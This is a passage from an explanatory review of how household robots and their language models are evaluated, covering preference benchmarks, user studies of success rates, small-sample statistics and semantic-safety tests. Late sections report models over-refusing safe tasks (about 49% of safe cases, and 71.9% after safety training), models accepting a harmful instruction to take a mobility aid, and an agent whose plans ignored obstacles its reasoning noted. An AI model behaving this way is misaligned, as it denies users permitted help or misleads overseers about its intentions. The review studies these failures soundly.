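Some prompts contained two preferences that the robot couldn't satisfy together. With these prompts, task success fell from 73.00% to 66.00%, and preference satisfaction fell from 63.40% to 47.75%. Neither preference clearly dominated.

The scoring is lenient because it uses the higher of the two satisfaction levels. A robot asked both to speed up and to slow down could get full marks for doing either. In a home, the two requests might come from different people, and the person whose request was ignored wouldn't think the robot had done the job well.

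In other prompts, the preference conflicted with the task. For example, the instruction might be to put food in the middle drawer when the person prefers to keep food in the upper one. The benchmark gives priority to the task, but π0.5 completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference instead in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. These percentages match 8, 7 and 9 out of 24 attempts. If there were 24 attempts, π0.5 completed the task only one more time than it followed the preference.

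The large share that achieved neither is more informative. A person given contradictory instructions would usually pick one or ask, but the robot often failed to carry out either. The researchers note that their scores don't measure whether a robot notices a conflict, weighs one preference against another or knows when to ask for help.

### Which preferences fit the test

The benchmark includes only preferences that people can express in words, that make sense in the existing LIBERO scenes, that the robot can satisfy without changing the task's goal, that software can score, and that apply to several tasks or layouts. If the robot already has the necessary skills, adding a preference to about five tasks takes roughly 20 minutes of human work.

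These conditions make the results easy to repeat, but they exclude much of what people care about, including preferences that a robot would have to infer from past behaviour, preferences that change, and subjective ones such as not wanting the arm to seem threatening. They also favour preferences with an obvious measure. Software can check "speed up" by counting steps, but "be careful with my grandmother's cup" could involve speed, grip, height and where the robot puts the cup down.

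People use many more criteria when they can choose their own. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare videos of robots and name the qualities they were judging. For the task of moving toast from a tray to a plate, 295 comparisons produced 41 different labels. Some labels probably meant the same thing, as "fast" and "efficient" might, but others named considerations that a designer could easily miss, such as whether the robot touched the toast with its gripper instead of using the spatula.

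The criteria also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, an annotator first judged whether each fold happened, and later looked for wrinkles and poor alignment. A robot could score well on a fixed list of preferences even after its owner has started caring about something else.

### Two studies with real robots

*LIBERO-PeRM* includes no tests on a physical robot, but *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, a study from the same month by Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), does. Their method, SPT, reduces the work of teaching a robot to follow known preferences on a new task.

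The robot first trains on tasks whose demonstrations have labels such as "grasp low" or "grasp high". It learns to follow these labels and to recognise which one a demonstration shows. It then labels the demonstrations of a new task itself and trains on them. The new demonstrations must already contain both ways of doing the task.

In simulation, Hong and colleagues tested five choices, such as taking a narrow or wide path around an obstacle. Software scored each choice with a fixed threshold, such as counting a path as wide if it strayed more than about 15 cm from a straight line. SPT followed the preference 83.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for ordinary training without labels on the new task. (The abstract gives 84.8%, but the results for the five choices average 83.8%.) Task success was almost the same, at 89.2% for SPT and 88.0% for ordinary training.

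Each preference has only two options, so a robot that ignores the request can still satisfy about half of them by chance. The 59.4% is therefore only about nine percentage points above what that robot would score.

In tests on a real arm, the robot had to transfer path preferences from carrying objects to pushing a bowl, and a preference for direct or bank shots from air hockey to billiards. With SPT, it followed the preference in 37 of 40 trials and completed the task in 38, so it did both in 35 to 37 trials. With ordinary training, it completed the task in 36 trials but followed the preference in only 21, about what would be expected by chance.

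In another simulated test, the user specified two preferences at once. Hong and colleagues reported how often an attempt completed the task and satisfied both preferences. The table compares that figure with the range of values possible given the separate scores.

| Training | Task success | Followed both preferences | Possible range for achieving everything | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
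| Earlier tasks only | 33.8% | 62.5% | 0–33.8% | 29.4% |
| New task, without labels | 90.6% | 42.5% | 33.1–42.5% | 40.0% |
| New task, with SPT's labels | 90.6% | 93.8% | 84.4–90.6% | 88.8% |

The first row shows why the joint figure matters. That robot followed both preferences in most attempts but usually failed the task, so the satisfaction score of 62.5% alone would lead the robot's owner to expect far too much.

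Other preferences are a matter of degree. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, taught robots to wipe a table with more or less pressure in simulation, and to fold a T-shirt more or less tightly with a real arm and a human partner. Their score is the average distance between where the gripper went and where it should have gone for the requested style. A small mistake therefore adds less to the score than a large one, whereas a path in SPT's obstacle test is either wide or narrow.

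TacStyle represents each style as a single number, z. Training arranges the numbers so that the difference between two of them is proportional to the difference between the movements:

|z₁ − z₂| ≈ β · d(movement 1, movement 2)

Here d measures how far apart the movements are, and β is a constant that the system learns. GPT-4o mini receives descriptions of only the two extremes, such as the loosest and tightest folds, and chooses a number in between. Its instructions define a slight change as 10–20% of the range. If the loosest fold is 0, the tightest is 1 and the robot is currently at 1, a request to fold "a bit more loosely" should move it to between 0.8 and 0.9.

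TacStyle matched the requested styles more closely than models that responded to the words directly, unless those models had labels for every style in the training data. It also kept loosening or tightening the fold when given the same request again, while the other models soon settled on one tightness.

The main results give only the style error, not a task success rate, so they don't show whether the robot wiped the table clean or folded the shirt properly. The score also uses position as a substitute for force. In the simulation, a lower gripper presses harder, but the same height would produce more pressure on a slightly taller table.

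Robledo and colleagues used another language model to write the requests, and no users judged the results. The error therefore measures how close the robot came to a target, but not how large a difference must be before a person would notice or mind it.

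## What a success rate tells the people who would use the robot

Researchers use task success rates to compare robot models, but an owner has to decide whether to let a robot attempt a particular job in their kitchen, quite possibly one nobody has tested it on. In early 2026, researchers studied how people outside robotics use published test results to make that decision.

They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Of the remaining 101 people, 74 had little or no experience with robots. Each person considered 16 short jobs, such as putting a carrot on a plate or pushing down the lever of a toaster. The jobs, videos and results came from published research on robot models, and the average success rate was about 66%.

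### Four kinds of information

Before watching the robot attempt a job, participants read up to four pieces of information about it. For putting a can of Coke in a basket, these were:

- **The robot's estimated success rate:** 3 out of 5, or 60%.
- **How it might fail:** by dropping the can on the counter instead of in the basket.
- **Its record on a similar task:** 7 successes out of 10 at moving an aubergine from the sink to a pot.
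- **How it had failed at the similar task:** by missing the aubergine and hitting the sink.

The "estimates" were the model's actual test results for that job, worded as if the robot had made a forecast. The study therefore shows how people use an accurate estimate, but not whether a robot can produce one. For an untested job, the robot would have to predict its own success rate, and it could be badly wrong.

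Participants also couldn't see that some records of similar tasks came from a different model than the one they were judging. For example, the aubergine results came from a model called OpenVLA and the Coke results from one called Baku, but the text presented both as the history of one robot. Several other pairs had the same problem.

### What the information changed

The results supported the researchers' first hypothesis, that this information would help people feel equipped to judge the robot, and partly supported their second, that it would make people more willing to use the robot. The amount of information explained 0.8% of the variation in how comfortable people felt about the robot doing the job in their own home, and 1.1% of the variation in whether they trusted it to work alone. The success rate itself explained about 26% of the variation in each. The gap is large, though the comparison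 is rough because, judging by the test statistics, these figures seem to come from different kinds of analysis.

Descriptions of failures didn't make people more comfortable. That isn't a flaw in the descriptions, since someone who learns that the robot may push a pot towards the edge of the stove has good reason to feel less comfortable.

The researchers also checked whether people could predict what the robot would do in the video. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions, and with it they were still right only 61.9% of the time. If the videos had succeeded as often as the reported rates imply, people would have been right about 66% of the time by always predicting success, and about 76% of the time by predicting success only when the rate was above 50%. The scoring may have been harsh, though, because it counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

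When participants chose "strongly agree", the highest rating for confidence that the robot would succeed, its average estimated success rate was only about 76%. The researchers suggest that people may expect too much of a robot with a good score. But a person can be confident in a robot and still expect it to fail now and then.

The third hypothesis was that people would find all four kinds of information useful, and the estimated success rate most of all. The results supported only the first part. After the study, 84% of participants considered the success rate on a similar task useful, 79% the estimated success rate, 71% the past failures and 63% the possible failures. The estimated success rate was not significantly more useful than everything else.

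Participants were almost evenly split, with 30 comments favouring the estimates and 31 favouring the "real data" from similar tasks. Eleven people were sceptical of the estimates, which were in fact genuine results for the job in question that the researchers had labelled as estimates. The label led these people to discount the results, sometimes in favour of results for a different job. A company that describes its robot's abilities should therefore say which numbers are measurements and which are predictions.

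### Two robots that both succeed 80% of the time

In the study's data, one robot put soup in the fridge and another moved a pot from the stove to the sink. Each succeeded four times out of five. When the first failed, it grasped the can and then stopped. When the second failed, it didn't grip the pot and moved it around on the stove, towards the edge. An owner might accept the first robot and refuse the second, although their success rates are identical.

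Many participants wanted to know about such differences. When the researchers asked what else would help, the most common request, from 38 people, was for more of the same four kinds of information. There were 23 comments about the rate and type of failures. Seven people asked how bad a failure could be, and five asked whether the robot could recover. Others wanted to know about the robot's strength, its sensors or how it would perform in a different room.

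Eight people asked about speed. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. They argue that this matters less in a home, where the robot can work while the owner is out. But that only helps if the owner is willing to leave the robot unattended, so the value of a slow robot depends partly on how it fails.

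The researchers then set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and talked to 14 people. The robot repeatedly tried to put cans of soup on a shelf. It usually succeeded, but sometimes it failed to grasp a can, pushed one into the shelf or dropped one on the table. People again found all four kinds of information useful. There were no significant differences between the four, but a sample this small could reveal only a very large one.

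Their concerns were more concrete than those of the online participants. One person worried about a can falling on their ceramic floor, and another asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone. People also asked how much space the robot needed and how long it would take. Three wanted the robot to be roughly as capable as a human.

Robotics researchers had already made a similar request in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), which recommended describing failures in words, reporting the test conditions and using several measures alongside the success rate. A short description of the most common failure and the worst would take little extra work, since someone usually watches the trials.

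### When people disagree about success

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, tested whether ordinary people would apply the same standard as researchers. They showed 326 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. In some videos the robot failed, and in others it failed and then succeeded.

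Participants agreed with the researchers 94% of the time about whether the robot had succeeded. Most of the disagreement came from a video in which the robot left the bottle on the table and threw away a reusable thermos. Of the people who saw it, 42% considered it a success. The overall agreement is reassuring about clear cases, but people may disagree much more when the robot does something close to, but not exactly, what they asked.

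Violette and colleagues also had participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss before each video. They combined each choice with the person's confidence to get a score from −5 (certain of the coin) to 5 (certain of the robot). The table shows how the score changed after people saw one failure.

| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle but couldn't pick it up | −3.40 |
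| Reached for the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put the thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

The evidence that the kinds of failure differ is fairly weak, and it narrowly missed the researchers' threshold after they corrected for running several tests. If the pattern is real, people's confidence has little to do with the harm done. Throwing away someone's thermos does more harm than failing to pick up a bottle, which only wastes some time. Participants may have reasoned that a robot able to put a stapler in the bin could physically do the same with a bottle, which is sensible when betting on its next attempt.

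When a robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, people rated it about the same as one that succeeded immediately. After seeing the robot succeed in two more videos, 95% of all participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. They based their optimism on very few attempts, and a person was secretly steering the robot in every video.

### How little five attempts can show

Published success rates are often based on small samples too. In the online study, 11 of the 16 rates were each based on five attempts, and seven of those 11 were four successes out of five.

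A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. For four successes out of five, it runs from about 28% to 99.5%. A robot with a true rate of 28% would still succeed at least four times out of five in about one test in 40, and a robot that almost never fails would occasionally fail once in five attempts. If the owner needs the job done every day, the low end of the range means about 260 failures a year and the high end about two.

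That range comes from an exact but cautious method. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which has language models design training for robots, uses the Wilson interval, a common alternative:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies the formula to a success rate of 80%.

| Successes | Attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
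|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 38–96% |
| 8 | 10 | 49–94% |
| 16 | 20 | 58–92% |
| 80 | 100 | 71–87% |

Comparing two success rates is even harder. In the online study, Baku put soup in the fridge four times out of five but put a bottle of tea in the fridge door only one time out of five. If the model were equally good at both tasks and succeeded five times in total, the successes would split at least this unevenly about 21% of the time. So when participants read that the robot was good with soup and bad with tea, the difference may have been due to chance.

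*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy by conventional statistical standards. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts at a task before making claims about that task. Running that many trials is far more practical in a simulator than with a real robot.

Researchers can learn more from each attempt by scoring partial progress. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one such method needed 18 trials to establish a difference that would have taken 80 trials scored only as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success*, by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, presents a way to compare policies on a range of measures with few trials. Such scores could also reflect whether the robot stopped safely or dropped the can, much as benchmarks already give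 partial credit for following a preference.

However, these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. A hundred attempts with one can in one laboratory are good evidence of how the robot will handle that can, but very weak evidence of how it will handle a glass jar in someone's flat. The review makes the same point about claims that a robot can handle new objects, which should be judged by how many objects the researchers tried.

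The robot company Figure AI has tested its robot more widely. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the company reports that the robot completed 56% of whole tasks across 30 homes it had not seen before, counting any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. If the robot tended to either succeed or fail throughout a given home, the test would be about as informative as 30 independent attempts, and the Wilson interval would be about 39% to 72%. A buyer would also want to know which homes the robot did poorly in and why.

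### Judging a robot by living with it

The online participants watched someone else's robot on a screen and imagined it in their own home, so they had nothing to lose if it failed. The tasks were short and mostly involved a fixed robot arm in a kitchen, and none specified a personal preference for how to do them. The researchers also don't know whether people would judge a robot more accurately after using it for weeks and seeing its failures firsthand.

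Even researchers with a robot in a real home sometimes rely on video when they survey people about it. *Astro, I'm Home!* (Fischer et al., 2026) studied Amazon's Astro, a wheeled robot that patrols and monitors a house. The researchers kept it in a home for two months, made a video of less than three minutes showing its abilities and problems, and surveyed people who had watched the video.

People have lived with robots in other studies, but those robots didn't do chores. Eight families in *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) each spent about four days with a robot that reminded them of their routines. Participants in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) spent six weeks with a small robot that guided them through therapy exercises.

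In two studies, robots did physical work for disabled users, who controlled them for much of the time. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) tested a four-legged robot with an arm in the home of a person with limited mobility. The robot moved into position by itself for jobs such as fetching an apple or microwaving food, but the user needed a short practice session before most jobs. He also said whether he would rather have help from the robot or from a person, which a success rate doesn't measure.

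The longer study, *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), lasted 12 days. A man who couldn't move his hands controlled a wheeled robot through sleeves that detected faint muscle signals in his forearms. Software helped the robot line up with objects, move between rooms and avoid collisions. He used the robot for 11 tasks, including drinking, opening doors and positioning a tablet to photograph an aquarium. The researchers typically had to retrain the software for interpreting his signals twice a day, a burden that a success rate for any of the tasks would not show.

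No 2026 study appears to have followed ordinary households living with a robot that did a range of chores by itself. Such a study could use the measures recommended in the review *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026). These include how often everyday problems occur, such as the robot failing to return to its charger or responding to speech that wasn't meant for it, and how well the robot recovers and fits into people's routines.

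## Why judging a robot differs from judging a chatbot's text

Until someone runs a study like that, much of the evidence about how a robot would behave in a home comes from asking its language model questions. Developers can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon without breaking anything. The answers show whether the model can identify a danger, but not whether a robot using that model would avoid it.

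Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, a prominent test of this kind, mainly covers what Sinha and colleagues call semantic safety.

### Physical and semantic safety

Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. If x(t) is the state at time t and F is the set of unsafe states, the requirement is

x(t) ∉ F at every time t

F might include every state in which the arm presses against someone's face. Engineers have spent decades developing methods for requirements of this form, and some of these methods give strong assurances.

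A robot can meet that requirement and still fail on semantic safety. For example, it can start a fire by gently lowering a blanket onto a space heater, even if it hits nothing. Nobody could list every dangerous combination of objects like this in advance.

Sinha and colleagues treat physical and semantic safety as ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, the judgement depends more on context and the harm tends to come later. A collision does damage immediately, while an uncut blueberry can harm a one-year-old only once the child starts to eat it.

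### How ASIMOV turns injuries into questions

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the benchmark. The researchers used text and image generators to turn real-world scenes and hospital injury reports into about 500,000 situations a robot might face, with 3 million instructions. A model's alignment rate is how often its judgments match human votes.

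Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which is much smaller. They produced its 319 written scenarios as follows:

1. A language model reads a report from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.
2. The model writes a short scene and an action for the robot, such as pointing to the child and telling the grandmother.
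3. A critic model comments on the draft, and the first model revises it.
4. Five people answer multiple-choice questions about the likeliest injury, its severity, the effect of the action and the severity afterwards.
5. The researchers discard scenarios on which the five disagree too much.

The benchmark also has 287 generated videos, in which people marked the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury. Another 164 images test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. For example, the prompt may state that each arm can lift 10 kg and ask the model to point to objects the robot can handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation.

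Discarding disagreements gives the test a clear answer key, but it removes the questions on which reasonable people differ. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with a near-consensus, but it is weak evidence of how the model would serve a household with unusual views.

The table gives results for models available in September 2025.

| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
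| Recognise whether the danger was severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same models |
| Judge the effect of an action | 74% correct, best models |
| Judge the severity after the action | 66% correct, best models |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models recognised danger better than they judged what to do about it. Always answering that the action made no difference would have scored 38%, so 74% reflects some understanding, but a robot has to judge its response to danger correctly. Models also did worse with videos than with written scenes, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. This gap matters because a robot working in a kitchen won't be given a written description of the scene.

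Current models are several generations newer. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model as it directs a robot's other software. The model has to refuse unsafe commands, predict whether a task is possible and ask for human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newest reasoning model for robots stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear, but doesn't give the number of trials.

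### Writing a constitution for a robot

Sermanet and colleagues also generated robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language. A constitution goes into the model's prompt, and the model checks proposed actions against it.

A language model derives the rules from the same sort of material that the questions come from. It then adds conditions and exceptions to rules that are too broad. For example, "never pick up a knife" would stop a robot from helping to cook. An amended rule might let it pick up a knife by the handle when nobody is within reach of the blade.

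The best generated constitution had a higher alignment rate (84.3%) than constitutions written by people. This figure averages two ways of prompting the model. For ordinary prompts, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* reports 87.7% with a constitution and 83.6% without one. The constitution therefore reduced disagreements with the human votes by a quarter, from 16.4% to 12.3%.

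Most of the agreement came from what the model already knew. The better argument for a constitution is that people can read it, object to a line and change it the same day. But like the notes in a planner's prompt, a constitution governs only the language model's decisions and doesn't control how hard the gripper closes.

### A correct plan and a crushed bag of chips

Sinha and colleagues separate three ways in which a robot can depart from what people want:

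- **Misaligned reasoning:** the plan itself is unacceptable. For example, a robot plans to turn off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance.
- **Misaligned action:** the plan is fine, but the movement isn't, as with the crushed bag of chips.
- **A mismatch between reasoning and action:** the robot might note that chips are fragile and need a light grip, then squeeze the bag anyway.

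A good result can also hide a mismatch. Suppose the robot lifts the bag of chips by its edge only because a cup is blocking the middle. The chips stay intact this time, but the robot may crush the next bag if no cup is in the way.

Question-and-answer tests can detect faulty reasoning, but someone has to run the robot and look in the bag to find crushed chips. They also need a record of the robot's reasoning to find a mismatch between that reasoning and what the robot did.

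Models can recognise a danger and still fail to deal with it, even when no robot moves. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,632 tasks based on generated scenes. A model sees one image or a sequence of images and chooses a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question, taking precautions or handing over to a person. It must also identify any danger and propose the next step. In the table, each row counts only answers that also passed the rows above.

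| Share of answers that passed (%) | Claude Opus 5.5, one image | GPT-6 Astra, one image | Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | GPT-6 Astra, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right response | 72.6 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Understood the danger | 69.6 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| Proposed suitable handling | 56.1 | 55.8 | 61.5 | 57.2 |

With single images, about 19% of Claude's answers that passed the first two checks failed on handling. The marking was fairly lenient, since an answer had to include only half of the precautions in the reference. If the reference listed slowing down and turning a pan's handle inwards, either one was enough.

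Tests in which robots act also reveal safety problems that success rates and written reasoning can hide. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes simulated tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time but were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. On another set of simulated tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. The paper also describes an agent that seemed careful in its written reasoning, where it discussed the obstacles in its way, but ignored those obstacles in its plans.

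### Text and robot evaluation compared

| | Judging a chatbot's text | Judging a robot |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | The words | The decision, the movement, its effects and how it looks to others |
| Whether errors can be undone | A reader can often ignore or correct a bad answer | A broken cup can't be unbroken, and an injury may be permanent |
| Cost of a trial | Usually seconds of computing | Robot time, someone to reset the scene, and possible damage |
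| Dependence on the scene | The prompt contains most of what matters | The same instruction may be safe in an empty room and unsafe beside a child |
| Who is affected | Mainly the person who asked | Also anyone within reach, including people who gave no instruction |
| Simulation error | Developers can test the actual chatbot directly | A simulator may misrepresent contact, soft objects and people |

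A robot's mistake can hurt someone before anyone has reviewed it, while a person reading a chatbot's advice usually has a chance to question it first. The contrast isn't absolute, since bad medical advice can do permanent harm and language models that run code can delete someone's files.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot can be offensive by making a rude gesture or rolling its eyes, which a check of its words would miss. Google DeepMind (2026) reports its robot model's compliance with harmful-content policies separately from its physical-safety test results.

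A robot's mistake early in a long task can also stay hidden until the robot touches an object later, as Kim and colleagues describe. Suppose a robot takes a cracked bowl from the cupboard, sets it on the table and fills it with hot soup. Someone judging each step separately might approve them all until the bowl breaks.

Sinha and colleagues note that testing a robot's safety in the real world is itself unsafe, as well as slow and expensive. For example, developers shouldn't use a real baby to test whether a robot will hand over an uncut blueberry. Physical trials can also miss rare accidents. A robot that causes an accident in one of every 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 trials without one. Developers therefore have to rely largely on questions and simulations, with a limited number of physical trials to check them.

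Those simulations can misrepresent a model's choices as well as the physics. *LEASH* (2026) tested language models that controlled robot arms, with tasks such as moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks involving people, but *LEASH* reports that models were more cautious around people in physical scenes. On the physical robot, none of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon completed either the cleaver or the knife task safely.

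In this case, the simulation made the models look more likely to help than they were. A developer who trusted the simulation could sell a robot that won't pass its owner a knife.

### Harm to people who gave no instruction

A robot can do what its user wants and still mistreat someone else. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models to make decisions a robot might face around people. Some answers were discriminatory, such as labelling people untrustworthy when they were described as mute but not when they were described as able-bodied. Models also accepted harmful instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid.

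Suppose a user wants a robot to take a housemate's walking stick. Every preference satisfaction score described so far would be high if the robot took it neatly, because these scores count only the user's wishes. If the robot learns from the user's feedback, it may get better at taking the stick. The evaluation therefore needs a separate way to account for the housemate's objection.

Models have become much better at refusing plainly harmful goals. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a 2024 benchmark, SafeAgentBench, in which the most cautious agent using GPT-4 rejected only 10% of detailed hazardous household tasks. In Cui and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 never chose to pursue a prohibited goal, and GPT-6 Astra chose to in about 1% of cases or fewer. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, and Cui and colleagues scored answers, not robot runs.

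Models can also be too cautious. In 49.2% of cases where a single image showed a task that was safe to carry out, Claude did something other than simply proceed. Cui and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 40,000 safety examples. In sequences that needed a safety intervention, training reduced the rate at which it wrongly went ahead from 75.0% to zero. But its rate of holding back when it could safely continue rose from 10.5% to 71.9%.

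### Putting shared rules and personal wishes in order

Shared rules protect people who have no say in what the robot does. A visitor can't check the preferences of every household they enter, and a child can't negotiate with the robot's owner. Shared rules also let a manufacturer test for the same dangers before selling the robot, and give people outside the household a standard to hold the manufacturer to.

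People know things about their own bodies and homes that a general rule leaves out, such as which side they feel unsafe having a robot approach from. Too much protection can also take away the independence a robot is supposed to provide. If someone can't reach a knife and the robot refuses to pass one, they may not be able to cook.

A reasonable way to combine the two is to let shared rules decide which plans are allowed, then let the user's preferences choose among those plans:

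choose the plan p with the highest U(p), provided that rᵢ(p) ≤ Lᵢ for every shared rule i

Here U measures how well a plan suits the user, rᵢ is the risk covered by rule i, and Lᵢ is the most risk that rule allows. APRICOT, the system for putting groceries in a fridge, treated collisions the same way. If the rules allow no plan, the robot should explain why and ask what to change.

Combining the owner's preferences and the risk of harm into one score would be less safe than setting a separate limit on the risk. Suppose the owner values carrying hot soup quickly past a child 5 points more than waiting, and the designer subtracts 100 points multiplied by the chance of a scald. If that chance is 2% when the robot hurries and close to zero when it waits, the penalty for hurrying is 2 points, so hurrying still scores higher. A rule that limits the chance to 0.1% excludes hurrying, however much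 the owner wants the soup.

The limits can't all be zero, since almost any movement near a person carries some risk. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) uses numerical rules based on an international safety standard for industrial robots. In one example, a robot may move at no more than 30% of its maximum speed when a person is less than a metre away. Its owner could reasonably make such a rule stricter, but not looser:

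allowed speed = min(shared limit, owner's limit)

Someone who is easily startled could set 15%. A request for 60% would leave the limit at 30%.

The language model shouldn't be the only thing enforcing these rules. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* puts them in the model's prompt, but also monitors compliance with separate software and requires the robot to stop if its camera disconnects. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes several layers of safeguards for the same reason, and warns that its detection of people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

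Some exceptions should depend on who bears the risk. An adult might choose to have their own coffee hotter than the default, but they shouldn't be able to accept the risk of a scald for a child.

The remaining question is who writes the shared rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* suggests a common base that people can tailor locally. Human votes could help separate the base rules from the local ones. If nearly everyone agrees that an action is dangerous, a rule against it probably belongs in the base. If people disagree and the risk falls only on those who accept it, the household can decide.

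Votes are a poorer guide when a rule suits most people but harms a few. A majority might approve of a rule that robots keep away from anyone who moves unpredictably, but some people with tremors would then get no help.
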